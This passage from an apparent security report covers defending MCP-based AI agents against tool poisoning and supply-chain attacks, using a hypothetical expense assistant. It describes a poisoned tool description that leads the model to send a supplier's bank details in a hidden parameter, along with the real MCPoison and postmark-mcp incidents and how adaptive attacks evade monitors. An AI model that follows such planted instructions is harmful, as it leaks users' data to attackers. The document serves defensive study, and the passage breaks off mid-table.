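Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) uses a decision tree, a series of questions whose answers lead to an action instead of a number. For the expense assistant, the company might ask whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, whether it exposes bank details and whether staff can work without the currency server. If all three answers are yes, the action might be to disconnect the server immediately. If nobody is exploiting the flaw and a tested control already blocks the theft, the action might be to repair it in the next scheduled update.

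OWASP is drafting an SSVC method for agents and intends SSVC to be used alongside scoring, though people sometimes treat it as an alternative. The company would use the AIVSS band to see how severe a finding is and the SSVC decision tree to help choose a response that fits its circumstances.

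## What can supply-chain provenance checks establish?

The expense assistant's host passed an edited tool description to the model because nobody compared it with the text the clerk had approved. A company can run this and other provenance checks on a tool, but none of them shows what the tool will do with a supplier's bank details.

### What each check proves

| Check | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
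|---|---|---|
| Publisher identity | The publisher controls a particular account or internet domain | Whether the publisher is honest |
| Digital signature | Someone with a particular key signed these exact files | What the files do, and whether a thief used the key |
| Build attestation | A named build service made this package from stated source code | Whether the source code is safe |
| Hash or version pin | The content, or only the version number, matches an earlier record | Whether the recorded copy was safe |
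| Bill of materials | The publisher lists these components | Whether the list is complete and the components are safe |
| Registry review | The entry passed that registry's checks on that day | Anything the registry does not check, and later changes |
| Transparency log | Someone publicly recorded this signature at a certain time | Whether anyone has examined the entry |
| Description comparison | The model would read the same text that a reviewer approved | How the tool behaves, and whether the approved text was safe |

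A cryptographic hash is a short value computed from a file or text, and changing one character produces a completely different value. To sign a release, the publisher uses a private key to produce a signature over the release's hash. Anyone with the matching public key can check that signature. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) describes a design in which the signature covers one exact version of an MCP server, including its code and dependencies. The host stores the publisher's public key and checks every later release against it. If the publisher adds a hidden routine or updates a dependency to a compromised version, then signs the result, the release still passes this check.

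A build attestation is a signed record of how a package was made. The main framework for these records is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), an SLSA record includes the builder's identity, the build instructions and the hashes of dependencies. Checking the record can reveal that an intruder replaced the finished package without using the build service, but not that a developer put a malicious line in the source code, because the build service will build that line as written.

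The host also needs an expected builder and source to check against. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026) lists SLSA's three ways to set this expectation. The producer can state it, the source code can contain it, or the host can accept the builder and source of the first release it receives and compare later releases with them. This last method, trust on first use, is convenient, but if the first release is hostile, the host will accept its builder and source as the expected ones.

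Sigstore, a free signing service, ties each signature to a login identity and uses a short-lived key, so publishers have no long-term key to protect. It records signatures in a public transparency log called Rekor. Publishers who watch the log can spot signatures that someone else made in their name.

A version pin is weaker than a hash because it fixes only a label. For container images, which package a program with everything it needs to run, a tag such as "1.0.0" can later point to different contents. A digest is a hash of the image, so it always refers to the same contents.

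When researchers announce a flaw in a library, a company can search its tools' bills of materials to find which tools include that library. *Codebase-Memory* (2026) describes an MCP server that comes with checksums, Sigstore signatures, an SLSA attestation and a bill of materials, which lists seven bundled dependencies.

Most of these checks apply to files, and the company has no files for the currency server. The vendor could provide a signed package with a valid attestation, but the company could not confirm that the vendor's computers were running it. The company can verify the server's domain and inspect what the server sends, so comparing descriptions is the most useful provenance check for this tool.

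### A hash check on the currency tool

The check has to cover everything in the tool's entry that could influence the model or the host. After the intruder's edit, a comparison would give these results:

| Part | Result | Why the check includes it |
|---|---|---|
| Server address | Same | A server can move to another operator's computers under the same name |
| Name | Same | The model and host use it to select the tool |
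| Display title | Same | The clerk may rely on it |
| Description | Changed: asks for the supplier's payment details | The model treats it as guidance |
| Input schema | Changed: has a new `reference` parameter | Parameter names and descriptions can contain instructions, and parameters carry data out |
| Output schema | Same | It can also contain text that the model reads |
| Annotations | Same | The host may use them to decide when to ask for confirmation |

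The host could run the check as follows:

1. At approval, the host requests the tool list with the clerk's authorization, and a reviewer reads every entry in full.
2. The host puts each entry into a standard form by sorting the field names and removing spaces between fields. It leaves the text inside the fields alone, since an attacker could hide a change in invisible characters.
3. It computes a SHA-256 hash of each entry and stores it with the full text, the server address, the date and the reviewer's name.
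4. Whenever a new list arrives, the host repeats steps 2 and 3 in memory and compares the results with the stored baseline before any of the new text reaches the model.
5. It also compares the set of tool names, so that an added tool counts as a change.

The host needs to keep the full text because a hash can show that something changed but not what changed. Hashing each entry separately also prevents some false alarms, because a hash of the whole list would change if the order of the tools did. The Model Context Protocol recommends, but does not require, that servers return their tools in a consistent order.

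Each tool list also carries a marker that shows whether clients can safely share the list across users, according to Model Context Protocol. The marker and the list's lifetime only control caching, so the host can leave them out of the hash. But if a server offers different tools to different users, the company needs a baseline for each set of permissions.

The check should run every time the host fetches a list, including when a cached copy expires. If cached copies last five minutes and the company scans only at night, an intruder could poison the description in the morning and restore it before the scan. The check has to run on the clerk's own host, or on a gateway in front of it, because a hostile server could send a clean list to a separate scanner.

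If the check finds a mismatch, the host should withhold the changed entry from the model, disable the tool and show a reviewer the old and new text side by side. Continuing with the old description would be risky, since whoever made the unexplained change may also control the server. If the reviewer accepts the change, the new text becomes the baseline. The host should also disable the tool if the check crashes. The clerk would then have to convert currencies another way for a while, which is a minor disruption, but losing a tool the business depends on could be serious.

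Many of the mismatches will come from legitimate changes. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of 21,643 MCP servers, found that half of those with several versions had changed what they advertised, and two in five had done so silently. Another 370 had moved to a different host address under the same name. Silent changes were associated with triple the odds of a high-severity security finding, although this doesn't show that the changes caused the flaws. A reviewer who sees many harmless changes may start approving changes by habit, so the comparison should highlight new parameters and instructions.

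*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) followed descriptions in an MCP registry for 89 days and found that rechecking mainly the servers that have changed before misses too many changes. It recommends tying each approval to the exact content approved and also rechecking all servers periodically. The study measured registry descriptions, not the text that running servers send, so it does not establish how often a company should recheck live tools.

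The company would probably have to add this check itself. *MCP-38* (March 2026) reported that MCP clients did not alert users when a tool's definition changed and that the protocol had no built-in way to verify tool definitions.

### MCPoison: approval tied to a name

A flaw in the coding agent Cursor came from approvals that covered a name instead of the contents it referred to. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), of the security company Check Point, called it MCPoison in *CVE-2025-54136*.

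Cursor can read MCP settings from a file in a shared code project. Each entry has a name, a command that starts an MCP server and the command's arguments. Cursor asked the user to approve an entry once and then trusted any later entry with the same name. An attacker who could edit the project could add a harmless command, wait for a colleague to approve it and replace it with a malicious one. Cursor then ran the new command without asking, and ran it again each time the colleague opened the project. Check Point's demonstration gave the attacker continuing remote access to the colleague's computer.

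Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released a fix in version 1.3 on 29 July. Charikov and colleagues confirmed that any change to the settings, even an added space, now requires a new approval.

The public record, MITRE's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025), gives a CVSS 3.1 score of 7.2. In an SSVC assessment included in the record, the US cybersecurity agency CISA found no known exploitation but rated the technical impact as total. The weakness is labeled CWE-78, operating-system command injection. As with the Strands flaws, the label describes the command, although the fix was to the approval step.

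Cursor's fix would not be enough for the expense assistant. The clerk's settings contain the currency server's address, but the server sends the tool description later, so a host that checked only its settings file would miss the edit to `convert_currency`.

### postmark-mcp: a working package that turned hostile

In September 2025, the security company Koi discovered that an MCP server called `postmark-mcp` was stealing email. The package was on npm, a public registry for JavaScript code, and let agents send messages through the email service Postmark. According to Koi, the publisher was a software engineer in Paris who used a real name and had a history of legitimate projects. The first fifteen versions worked properly, but version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a blind copy of every email to the developer's server.

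Postmark said that the package was an impersonation and that the company had never published its MCP server on npm. The developer had copied the code from Postmark's official project on GitHub.

Several provenance checks would have passed version 1.0.16:

- The npm account belonged to the same developer as before. Checking whether Postmark owned it would have exposed the impersonation, but checking only for a consistent publisher would not.
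- If the developer had signed every release, the hostile version would have carried a valid signature.
- An attestation could have shown correctly that the package came from the developer's source code, hostile line included.
- Koi reported that nothing else changed in version 1.0.16, so a comparison of tool descriptions would have found no difference.

A company that had pinned an earlier version would have avoided the theft until it chose to update. A reviewer who compared the code before updating would have had a good chance of seeing the new line. But a company that first installed version 1.0.16 and used it as its baseline would have kept the backdoor, and every later hash check would have passed.

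Semgrep's *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm* (2025) points out that npm's planned security changes, such as two-factor authentication and trusted publishers, would not have prevented this attack. Those measures make it harder to publish from someone else's account, but this developer used their own. Users could have avoided the attack by downloading the server from Postmark's GitHub project.

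The developer deleted the package after Koi made contact, but this did not remove the copies already on people's computers. A company that pins its tools therefore also needs to check the pinned versions against public warnings. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in an open vulnerability database, appeared on 26 September and identified 1.0.16 as the first malicious version.

The Hacker News (2025) dates the package's first upload to 15 September, only ten days before Koi's report, and counts 1,643 downloads in total. Koi's warning that a tool could be legitimate "for months" before turning hostile can therefore make the period of trust in this case sound longer than it was. Koi also estimated that 3,000 to 15,000 emails were leaking each day, but it was guessing how many downloads were in use and how much email each user sent. A rule that delayed new packages by a month would have stopped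 this one, though a more patient attacker could wait longer.

### When behaviour changes but the description does not

A remote server can change without giving users a new version number or new files to inspect, both of which `postmark-mcp` users had. *ProbeID* (2026) sent the same requests to tools on 16 MCP servers over 77 days and compared the responses with those from the first day. From day 22 onward, the same seven tools returned responses that differed from their first-day responses at every check, although every server's recorded version number stayed the same.

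These differences do not show that anyone attacked the tools. One of the seven tools reported current conditions, so its answers were supposed to change. The raw count later reached ten, but the researchers excluded three tools whose differences came from the researchers' own test set-up. A company using such a check would have to decide which changes were normal for each tool.

*ProbeID* also tested its method during a simulated rug pull. Across 16 tasks, the share of corrupted calls fell from 6.3% to 1.7% when the agent used the check.

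The currency tool would be fairly easy to test this way because its calls include a date. Converting 100 Danish kroner to euros at the rate for a fixed past date should always give the same amount. But in the invented theft, the server returned the correct amount and kept the bank details, so the server would pass this test.

Skills can have the same problem if they load instructions from elsewhere. In a scan of the public skill marketplace ClawHub, the security company Snyk (2026) found that 2.9% of skills fetched and executed outside content while running. Even after a reviewer approved such a skill and pinned its hash, its author could change the outside content without changing the skill. *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (Shen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gap in registries that store only a changeable link to a skill. The paper's proposed system, SIGIL,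 checks each skill against its audited record when the agent loads it.

### What the marketplace scans found

In February 2026, Snyk published a scan of 3,984 skills that found at least one security issue in 1,467 of them (36.82%). These issues included malware, but also passwords left in files and skills that read web pages an attacker might have written. Snyk's staff confirmed 76 skills as malicious, and eight of those were still available when the company published the results.

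| Study | Skills examined | What the researchers counted | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snyk | 3,984 | Any security issue | 1,467 | 36.82% |
| Snyk | 3,984 | At least one critical issue | 534 | 13.4% |
| Snyk | 3,984 | Confirmed malicious | 76 | 1.9% |
| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 | Likely malicious | 49 | 1.9% |

Snyk confused these categories in its headline, which reported "1467 Malicious Payloads" and prompt injection in 36% of skills. But the article's results show prompt injection in 2.6% of ClawHub skills. Shen and colleagues later repeated the figure of 1,467 malicious payloads, about nineteen times the number Snyk confirmed.

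A skill with a security flaw can be dangerous even if its developer meant no harm. Snyk's *280+ Leaky Skills* (2026), a separate article on the same marketplace, reported that 283 skills, or 7.1%, exposed credentials through insecure design. An attacker could use those credentials. The company should ask an honest developer to fix such a flaw, but it should remove a malicious skill and replace any credentials the skill could have read.

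The audit *ClawdPwned* found nearly the same share of malicious skills as Snyk. This supports a figure of around 2% only modestly, because both studies examined ClawHub and may have included many of the same skills. Shen and colleagues also cite a study that found more than 4,858 malicious skills and another that collected 238,180 skills. These numbers come from different collections, so dividing one by the other would not give a reliable rate.

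The true number of malicious skills on ClawHub could be higher or lower than 76. Snyk's malicious-code detector flagged 5.3% of the marketplace, or about 211 skills, and the unconfirmed ones could be false alarms or malicious skills that nobody had verified. Snyk reported that its critical-level detectors caught 90% to 100% of the confirmed malicious skills, but its reviewers appear to have found those skills by checking scan results. That figure is therefore of little use for estimating how many malicious skills the scan missed.

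Snyk also reported no false alarms from these detectors among 100 popular skills. With a sample that small, the true rate could still be almost 3%, which would mean more than 100 false alarms across ClawHub. The rate might be even higher for less popular skills.

When Snyk ran its scan, anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish on ClawHub without signing the skill or having it reviewed. The marketplace has since added automated scanning, but Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026) reports that scanners on ClawHub and another marketplace, skills.sh, failed to flag overtly malicious test skills. Trail of Bits advises organizations to keep their own curated collections, pin exact versions and control who can update them.

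### What registries verify

The official MCP Registry lists servers but does not host their code. According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, the registry checks that a publisher controls the GitHub account or internet domain in the server's name, and leaves security scanning to package registries and marketplaces. It is still in preview, and Model Context Protocol's *Registry Charter* gives no date for general availability of the registry's first stable interface.

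The registry also checks that a package's owner agreed to the listing. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Supported Package Types* sets out a different test for each kind of package:

| Package | What the registry checks |
|---|---|
| npm | The package's settings contain the server's registry name |
| PyPI (Python) and NuGet (.NET) | The package's README contains that name |
| Container image | A label in the image contains that name |
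| MCPB bundle, a downloadable file | The download address contains "mcp" |

Publishers of MCPB bundles must also supply a SHA-256 hash. The registry does not compare it with the file, but according to the documentation, MCP clients do so before installation. This protects users if someone replaces the file after the publisher records its hash, but not if the file was already malicious.

These rules would have limited the `postmark-mcp` impersonation but might not have prevented a listing. The developer could not have used a name tied to Postmark's domain, but they could have listed the package under their own GitHub account and passed every ownership check.

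The registry removes malware, spam, illegal content and completely broken servers, but Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* tells users to "assume minimal-to-no moderation". Other catalogues are more selective. *The Custody Envelope Threshold* (2026) notes that Docker describes its MCP Catalog as a curated collection of verified servers. The company would still need to find out what "verified" covers and whether Docker repeats the checks after an update.

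Ownership checks can also contain flaws. OSV's *CVE-2026-45781* (2026) describes how the MCP Registry skipped the label check on a container image if the image's host was limiting requests, so a publisher could link their registry name to an image they did not control. A code comment reproduced by GCVE shows that the developers deliberately put users' convenience ahead of strict checking during busy periods. They fixed the flaw in version 1.7.9. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Modelcontextprotocol/Registry package* lists another flaw that let an attacker reuse a publisher's login token from one registry on another.

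Nobody appears to have published a measurement of what share of MCP servers are signed. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026), which proposes a way for servers to prove their identity and permitted uses, observed in May that public servers did not publish attestation documents. But those documents are part of the proposal, so their absence doesn't show how many servers have ordinary signatures. *Codebase-Memory* offers weaker evidence. Its developers believe few open-source MCP servers combine signatures, build attestations and antivirus scanning as theirs does, but they did not conduct a survey.

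The security work in the Model Context Protocol's August 2026 roadmap focuses on agent identity and authorization, which would help a server recognize the agent calling it. None of the roadmap's five priority areas includes signing tool definitions or checking them for changes, so the expense assistant's host would still need its own baseline for `convert_currency`.

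## What can runtime enforcement stop?

Runtime enforcement can limit which data the currency vendor's server receives, which provenance checks can't do. Planted text can change the call the model proposes, but the host still applies the same rules to that call.

### A tool call at the decision point

The host applies its rules after the model proposes a call and before the host attaches a credential. For example, a model that has read the poisoned description might propose a conversion with the supplier's account number in the new `reference` parameter.

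| Step | What the host does | The poisoned conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | Establishes the user, server, tool and arguments | The clerk, the approved currency server, `convert_currency`, an amount, two currency codes and `reference` |
| Apply policy | Compares the call with the rules for that user and tool | The rules do not list `reference` |
| Decide | Allows, narrows, asks or denies | Denies |
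| Execute | Attaches a limited credential and sends the call | Sends nothing |
| Log | Records the call, the decision, the rule and the policy version | Records the blocked field, with the account number masked |

The host should take the user's identity from the login session, since planted text could make the model claim to act for someone else. The host can narrow a call by removing or restricting part of it, for example by dropping an extra field and sending the rest. It can also ask a person, holding the call until they decide. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, which defines such decisions, requires the host to block the action if no approver is available.

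Limited credentials reduce the damage if the host makes a wrong decision. The expense assistant's invoice token opens every supplier's invoices, although the clerk usually needs only a few. A token that opened only one supplier's invoices and expired after five minutes would expose much less.

### A policy for the currency tool

The company could write this policy for the host to enforce:

1. The assistant may call `convert_currency` only on the server that the company approved.
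2. The call may contain an amount and two currency codes, and nothing else.
3. The amount must be a number below 1,000,000 with no more than two decimal places. Both codes must be on the company's list of currencies.
4. If a call breaks a rule, or the check fails to run, the host blocks the call and alerts the security team. It also returns an error that names the broken rule, if there is one.

The host blocks the poisoned call because it contains a fourth field. The policy has no rule about hidden instructions, and the host applies it without reading the tool description. The host would therefore block the same call if the intruder reworded the instruction, or if the model had added the field by mistake. In the invented tests, the model sent the account number in 12 of 20 runs. With this policy on, the model might propose the same 12 calls, but the host would block all of them.

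After the error, the model can try again without `reference`, so the clerk may still get the amount in euros. If the intruder's server rejects calls without that field, the clerk loses a currency tool, but the bank details stay inside the company.

Without Rule 3, the model could put an account number in the amount field, since both are strings of digits. The limit does not fully prevent this, because the model can split a long number across several small ones. A stricter rule would require the amount to match an invoice that the clerk asked about, but then the host would have to record where each value came from.

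The original tool also accepts a date. The policy doesn't allow one, which works only if the field is optional and the vendor uses the current rate by default. If the company needs the rate on the invoice date for its accounts, it could allow a date in a fixed format. The auditor should then repeat the poisoned tests with the policy on, and run some ordinary conversions to check that the policy doesn't block them.

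### Permission policies

The currency policy is a permission policy, a set of rules about which tools an agent may call and with which arguments. Writing one by hand is practical for a tool with three fields but harder for `send_email`, because the right recipient depends on the clerk's request.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes such rules for each task. A language model reads the user's request and the tool definitions, then writes rules that allow or forbid particular calls. Ordinary code checks every call against the rules, applies the forbidding rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows. If the clerk asked to email a total to the finance manager, the rules could allow `send_email` only to that manager's address.

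The agent may learn during a task that it needs another tool, so Progent lets the model propose changes to the rules. Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ is a narrowing if:

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Progent automatically applies a policy change if it is a narrowing, meaning that the new policy allows nothing the old one blocked. A solver, a program that settles logical questions, tests this condition. Any other change needs approval, so planted text might fool the model into proposing a wider policy, but the change could not take effect unnoticed.

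Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, messaging, travel and office tasks in which attackers plant instructions in tool results. Attack success fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, with little change in completed tasks. On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, attack success fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these tests, the researchers automatically approved every proposed expansion to imitate a careless user.

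Attacks succeeded more often against Progent in an outside test. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against attacks that adapt to the agent after each failure. With GPT-4o-mini, these attacks succeeded 52.4% of the time against an undefended agent and 7.7% of the time against one using Progent. Progent also reduced the completion of ordinary AgentDojo tasks by up to 7 percentage points, depending on the model. The 7.7% and the earlier 1.0% come from different models and attacks, so the difference doesn't show that Progent itself became less effective.

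For tool poisoning, where the rules come from matters more than either figure. Shi and colleagues assume that the tool definitions are trustworthy when the model writes its first policy. In the expense assistant, the intruder has edited one of those definitions, so the model might write a rule that allows `reference`. Progent also accepts fixed rules written by people, and its generated rules can't allow anything the fixed rules forbid. The company should put its currency policy in the fixed rules and base it on the schema it approved.

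### Data-flow tracking

A permission policy can check that an email goes to an approved supplier, but it may not detect that the message contains a different supplier's bank details. Data-flow tracking labels values so that the host can check for this mismatch.

One common label lists who may read a value. If the program combines two values, only people who may read both can read the result. Suppose that the company and Supplier A may read A's account number, and the company and Supplier B may read B's. A message with both numbers may then go only to the company:

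{company, A} ∩ {company, B} = {company}

CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, combines such labels with two separate models. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how it works:

1. A planning model receives the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. A second, quarantined model extracts values from untrusted text. It can't call tools or send instructions to the planning model.
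4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and permitted readers.
5. Before each call, a policy checks the arguments and their labels and returns "allow" or "deny".

In the expense assistant, the account number would carry a label showing that the currency vendor may not read it. The interpreter could then refuse to send the number to `convert_currency` under any field name, even one the company had approved.

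Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, compared CaMeL with their own system, ToolFence, which records where sensitive arguments may come from. They used AgentDojo and 150 cases from MCPTox, the benchmark of poisoned descriptions by Wang and colleagues. These are their results with the model Qwen3-max:

| Defence | Attack success, AgentDojo | Tasks completed, AgentDojo | Attack success, poisoned descriptions | Tasks completed, poisoned-description benchmark |
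|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2% | 66.3% | 38.1% | 67.2% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 43.1% | 12.3% | 44.4% |
| ToolFence | 0.0% | 64.3% | 6.1% | 65.4% |

The task figures come from runs without an attack. CaMeL stopped every attack on AgentDojo but let through about one in eight that used poisoned tool descriptions. One likely reason is that a planning model has to know what its tools do, so a hostile description can reach the part of the system that CaMeL protects from hostile tool results. ToolFence writes its rules from a reviewed copy of each tool's schema, and only the agent sees the vendor's current text. Li and colleagues compared their own system with others, so an outside team should repeat the comparison.

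CaMeL's loss of 23 points on AgentDojo is consistent with other results. Ma and colleagues found that it was the most effective defence overall but reduced task completion the most on four of their five models. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran it on AgentDojo's banking tasks and found that turning on its policy checks halved the number of completed tasks. CaMeL was also slow in Li and colleagues' test, averaging 81.7 seconds per task, compared with 6.3 seconds without a defence and 10.3 with ToolFence.

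Labels that spread too widely cause much of this problem. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) explains that once confidential or untrusted data enters a conversation, it can restrict every later tool call. The paper introduces FIDES, a system that stores such data in variables and shows the model only what it needs. This keeps the rest of the conversation unrestricted.

Labels also protect only the parts of a system that track them. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) shows that CaMeL's protection of a single agent does not automatically cover messages between agents, because the receiving agent's planning model may treat planted text as a request. If the expense assistant passed its emails to a separate mail agent, it would have to pass on the labels too.

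### Isolation with network limits

Isolation confines a program to certain files and network addresses. The company could run its local servers in a sandbox, a restricted environment where they can't access the clerk's other documents. The sandbox would also stop a server from reading a password file, even if no tool call was involved.

Network limits work less well when the attacker controls an approved destination. The expense assistant has to contact the currency server to convert money, so an address-based rule would let the account number through as well. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives a similar example in which a sandbox permits email and planted text causes the agent to send data out in a plausible message.

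In *Flowsh*, Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026) measured the trade-off using GPT-6.2 Sol, a current OpenAI model. They compared three sandboxes with Flowsh, a command-line environment that tracks which files and websites each command uses. They ran the agent three times on each of 17 office tasks and planted attacks in emails, web pages and other sources.

| Set-up | Attack success, no approver | Tasks completed, no approver | Tasks completed, ideal approver | Approval requests per completed task |
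|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox, which allows everything | 100% | 94.1% | 96.1% | 6.7 |
| Standard sandbox, which allows common websites | 7.7% | 76.5% | 76.5% | 5.7 |
| Strict sandbox, with read-only files and few websites | 0% | 47.1% | 47.1% | 0 |
| Flowsh | 0% | 58.8% | 88.2% | 1.2 |

Kim and colleagues assumed the worst case, in which the attacker controls everything the model writes after it reads the planted text, so the 100% does not mean that GPT-6.2 Sol follows every planted instruction. The assumption also makes the zeros more informative, because they don't depend on the model's own resistance.

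The strict sandbox and Flowsh both stopped every attack, but Flowsh completed more tasks. The difference was much larger on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, where Flowsh completed 61.8% without an approver and the strict sandbox completed 2.2%. Flowsh's losses were concentrated in office tasks that used untrusted data. It completed all 18 runs without such data but only 12 of the 33 with it.

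Kim and colleagues, like Shi and colleagues, treat tool descriptions as trusted. A company worried about tool poisoning would have to label the vendor's description as untrusted. But that description is in the context for every request, so rules that restrict a model after it reads untrusted text would apply to everything the clerk does. For the expense assistant, labels that limit who may receive each value would be more practical.

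### Monitoring by another model

A second model can check whether a proposed tool call serves the user's request. Unlike a fixed rule, it can take into account what an email means or flag a payment that looks odd.

Li and colleagues used a model to judge every tool call made by a Llama 3.3 70B agent on Agent Security Bench. Attack success fell from 45.4% to 7.0%, but the agent took 3.6 times as long as it did without a defence. ToolFence, which uses fixed checks first and consults a model only when those checks don't cover a call, reduced attack success to 5.1% and took 1.8 times as long. When the researchers removed its checks on arguments (the recipient in a `send_email` call, for example), attack success rose to 24.0%.

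Attackers can also adapt their text to evade a model that looks for suspicious language. In the test by Ma and colleagues, the detector PIGuard stopped all of the benchmark's standard attacks on GPT-4o-mini, but adaptive attacks succeeded 28.0% of the time. PIGuard also removed harmless text that agents needed and cut task completion by a quarter to a half. A monitoring model is therefore more useful for checking calls that the fixed rules already allow than for replacing those rules.

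### Human approval

Human approval produced some of the best published results, but under favourable assumptions. The success rate of attacks against Progent on AgentDojo fell to 0% when a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion of it. Shi and colleagues assumed the reviewer knew a lot about security. Kim and colleagues used an ideal approver who rejected every call that the attack had influenced and accepted all others.

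Kim and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve about 93% of permission prompts and pay less attention as the prompts accumulate. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. The decline in attention is more worrying, because an attack may arrive after dozens of routine prompts.

Fewer prompts should help. At the rates from the office tasks, a clerk who makes 25 requests a week would get about 168 prompts with the lax sandbox and about 30 with Flowsh. Progent also prompts users rarely, since only 6% of its policy updates on AgentDojo were expansions.

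The wording of the prompt probably matters too. "Send this supplier's account number to the currency vendor?" describes the harm, which the clerk could not learn from "Allow `convert_currency`?" Kim and colleagues caution that nobody has tested whether the extra information in Flowsh's prompts leads to better decisions. The company should reserve prompts for unusual actions and let the currency policy block the extra field without asking, since the clerk has no good reason to approve it.

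### Rules about earlier steps

Some tool calls are safe only if something else happened first. For example, a payment may be acceptable if the payee appears in the company's records, and a deletion if the user approved it. Formal runtime verification expresses such conditions in logic and checks them against a record of the agent's actions.

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*. They wrote five general rules, each requiring prior approval for a type of risky action, such as deleting data or moving money. They then ran an existing monitoring program on recorded runs from AgentDojo and from STAC, a collection of attacks that build up over several harmless-looking tool calls.

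| Recorded runs | Runs that broke a rule | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o | 1,354 of 1,931 | 70.1% |
| STAC attack chains | 347 of 483 | 71.8% |
| AgentDojo runs without an attack | 36 of 123 | 29.3% |

A false-alarm rate of 29.3% is too high for automatic blocking. At that rate, about seven of the clerk's 25 weekly requests would trigger an alarm. The rate was high mainly because AgentDojo's records contain no approvals, so the monitor could only flag risky types of action, which legitimate tasks also include.

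More specific rules did better. On GPT-4o's banking runs, a rule that flagged every transfer caught 79.2% of successful attacks but also flagged 44.0% of harmless runs. A rule that flagged only transfers to payees absent from earlier account data caught 70.0% of the attacks and flagged 24.0% of the harmless runs. The study's general lesson is that a monitor needs authenticated records of where values came from.

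Kekatos and colleagues replayed old runs without blocking any calls, so the detection rates don't show how many attacks a live system would prevent. In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call, and in another 17.7% it fired at that call. A host could have stopped the harm in these cases if it had checked each call before sending it. But a live agent might have changed its plan after the block.

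### The Agent Control Standard

A company that writes good rules still needs a place in the host to enforce them. Microsoft observes that general policy programs can evaluate whether an action is allowed but don't specify when an agent should consult them. Developers have therefore scattered their controls across prompts, application code and separate filters. If the company moved the expense assistant to another host, it might have to rebuild its currency policy.

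OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* defines how agent platforms offer hooks, which are points where outside code can inspect or control the agent, and how safety policies work through them. This is meant to let a company use the same policy on different platforms. The standard also covers transparency, so that a company can see what an agent is, what it can access, what it did and why.

Fogel (2026), writing for the security company Pillar, a founding contributor to the standard, dates the public release of version 0.1.0 to 27 May 2026. 01net's *Agent Control Standard Launches Open Framework for Runtime Governance of AI Agents* reported that the project was still looking for agent platform developers to take part. The standard uses the open-source MIT licence, and no single company owns it. It has since become part of OWASP's GenAI Security Project.

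Microsoft's Agent Control Specification is a separate document also abbreviated ACS, so an auditor who reads that a product "supports ACS" should ask which one and which version. Support for either would show that the host has a place to apply a policy, but the auditor would still have to read the currency policy and test whether the host blocks the extra field.

### What enforcement leaves open

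An attacker can do harm through actions that the policy permits. The currency server could receive only an amount and two codes, as the rules require, and still return a false exchange rate, so the clerk might pay the wrong sum. The host would have to compare the result with another source to catch this. Shi and colleagues likewise exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, such as persuading an agent to choose one legitimate product over another.

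Vague requests make permitted harm more likely because they leave more decisions to outside text. For the expense assistant, "do what the supplier's email asks" is riskier than "send the supplier the March total". Ma and colleagues separated requests that named an action from those that told the agent to follow whatever instructions a document contained. Without a defence, the benchmark's standard attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 87.5% of cases with the open-ended requests and in 63.9% or less with more specific ones.

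Records of where a value came from don't help if someone has deceived the user. In one of ToolFence's tests, the system wrongly allowed 5 of 285 unauthorized proposals. All five came from a task in which the user's own request contained the attacker's account number, so the number had a legitimate source and passed the check.

Policies can also be incomplete. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent's guarantees depend heavily on correct and complete rules, and that people make mistakes when writing them. The currency policy, for example, does not cover email. If the planted text contained an instruction to email the bank details to a stranger, the host would need a separate `send_email` rule to block it.

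Blocking everything that the rules don't mention prevents many such leaks, but it also blocks legitimate work that nobody anticipated. When Li and colleagues stopped ToolFence from granting new permissions during a task, attack success hardly changed, but the agent completed only 35.8% of its tasks under attack, compared with 40.1% without any defence.

Some code never passes through the decision point. Progent can run as a proxy between an agent and its MCP servers, but Shi and colleagues warn that the proxy doesn't cover tools built into the agent. An auditor should therefore list every way the agent can act and check that the host's rules apply to each one.

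The host also can't see what a server does after receiving an approved call. With `postmark-mcp`, a user could have approved the right recipient and message, and the server would still have added its blind copy. A network limit might not have helped either, because the copy could leave through the same email service as the original. The currency server runs on the vendor's computers, so the company can't sandbox it. The company can only decide what to send and how far to trust the answer.

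## Why does a deployment need both layers?

The currency policy keeps bank details out of an extra field, but it can't detect whether the vendor has changed the tool. Comparing tool descriptions detects the change but doesn't limit what the model sends. The case for using both layers depends on whether each stops attacks that the other misses.

### Which layer catches which attack

In this table, runtime enforcement gets credit only if the company has written a suitable rule.

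| Attack | Example in the expense assistant | Provenance checks | Runtime enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
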